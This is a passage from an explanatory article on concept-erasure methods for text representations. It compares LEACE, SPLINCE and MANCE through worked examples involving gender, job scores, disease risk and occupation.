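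SPLINCE does not protect facts that nobody specifies, and it can make estimates of them less accurate than ordinary erasure would. Suppose the earlier example has a third number, $x_3$, and a patient's risk of some disease is $w = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$. After LEACE, the old weights for the disease give $0.8x_3$, with a mean squared error of 0.36. If SPLINCE protects only the job score, it replaces $x_1$ with $0.75x_2$, and the same weights give $0.45x_2 + 0.8x_3$. The error rises to 0.56 because the estimate of disease risk now includes information about the job.

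SPLINCE also can't erase an attribute while protecting every other fact. In the example, protecting both $y$ and $x_2$ would also protect gender, because $x_1 = (y - 0.8x_2)/0.6$. The longer the list of protected facts, the more likely they are to reveal the attribute together.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to do without a list of concepts to preserve, arguing that the concepts worth keeping are usually unknown. Their method removes an attribute in small steps. At each step, it finds the nearest unedited vectors and moves the edited vector only in directions in which those neighbors naturally vary. This is meant to keep the edited vector similar to one that real text could have produced, so that its other contents stay intact. They report that the method hides attributes better than Obliviator while damaging the other concepts they measured equally.

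But natural variation includes correlations between gender and other traits, such as occupation. If the women's biographies near a given vector are mostly nurses' and the men's are mostly surgeons', the natural way to make the vector less female may also make it less like a nurse's. The method has no constraint to keep the occupation the same unless someone adds one.
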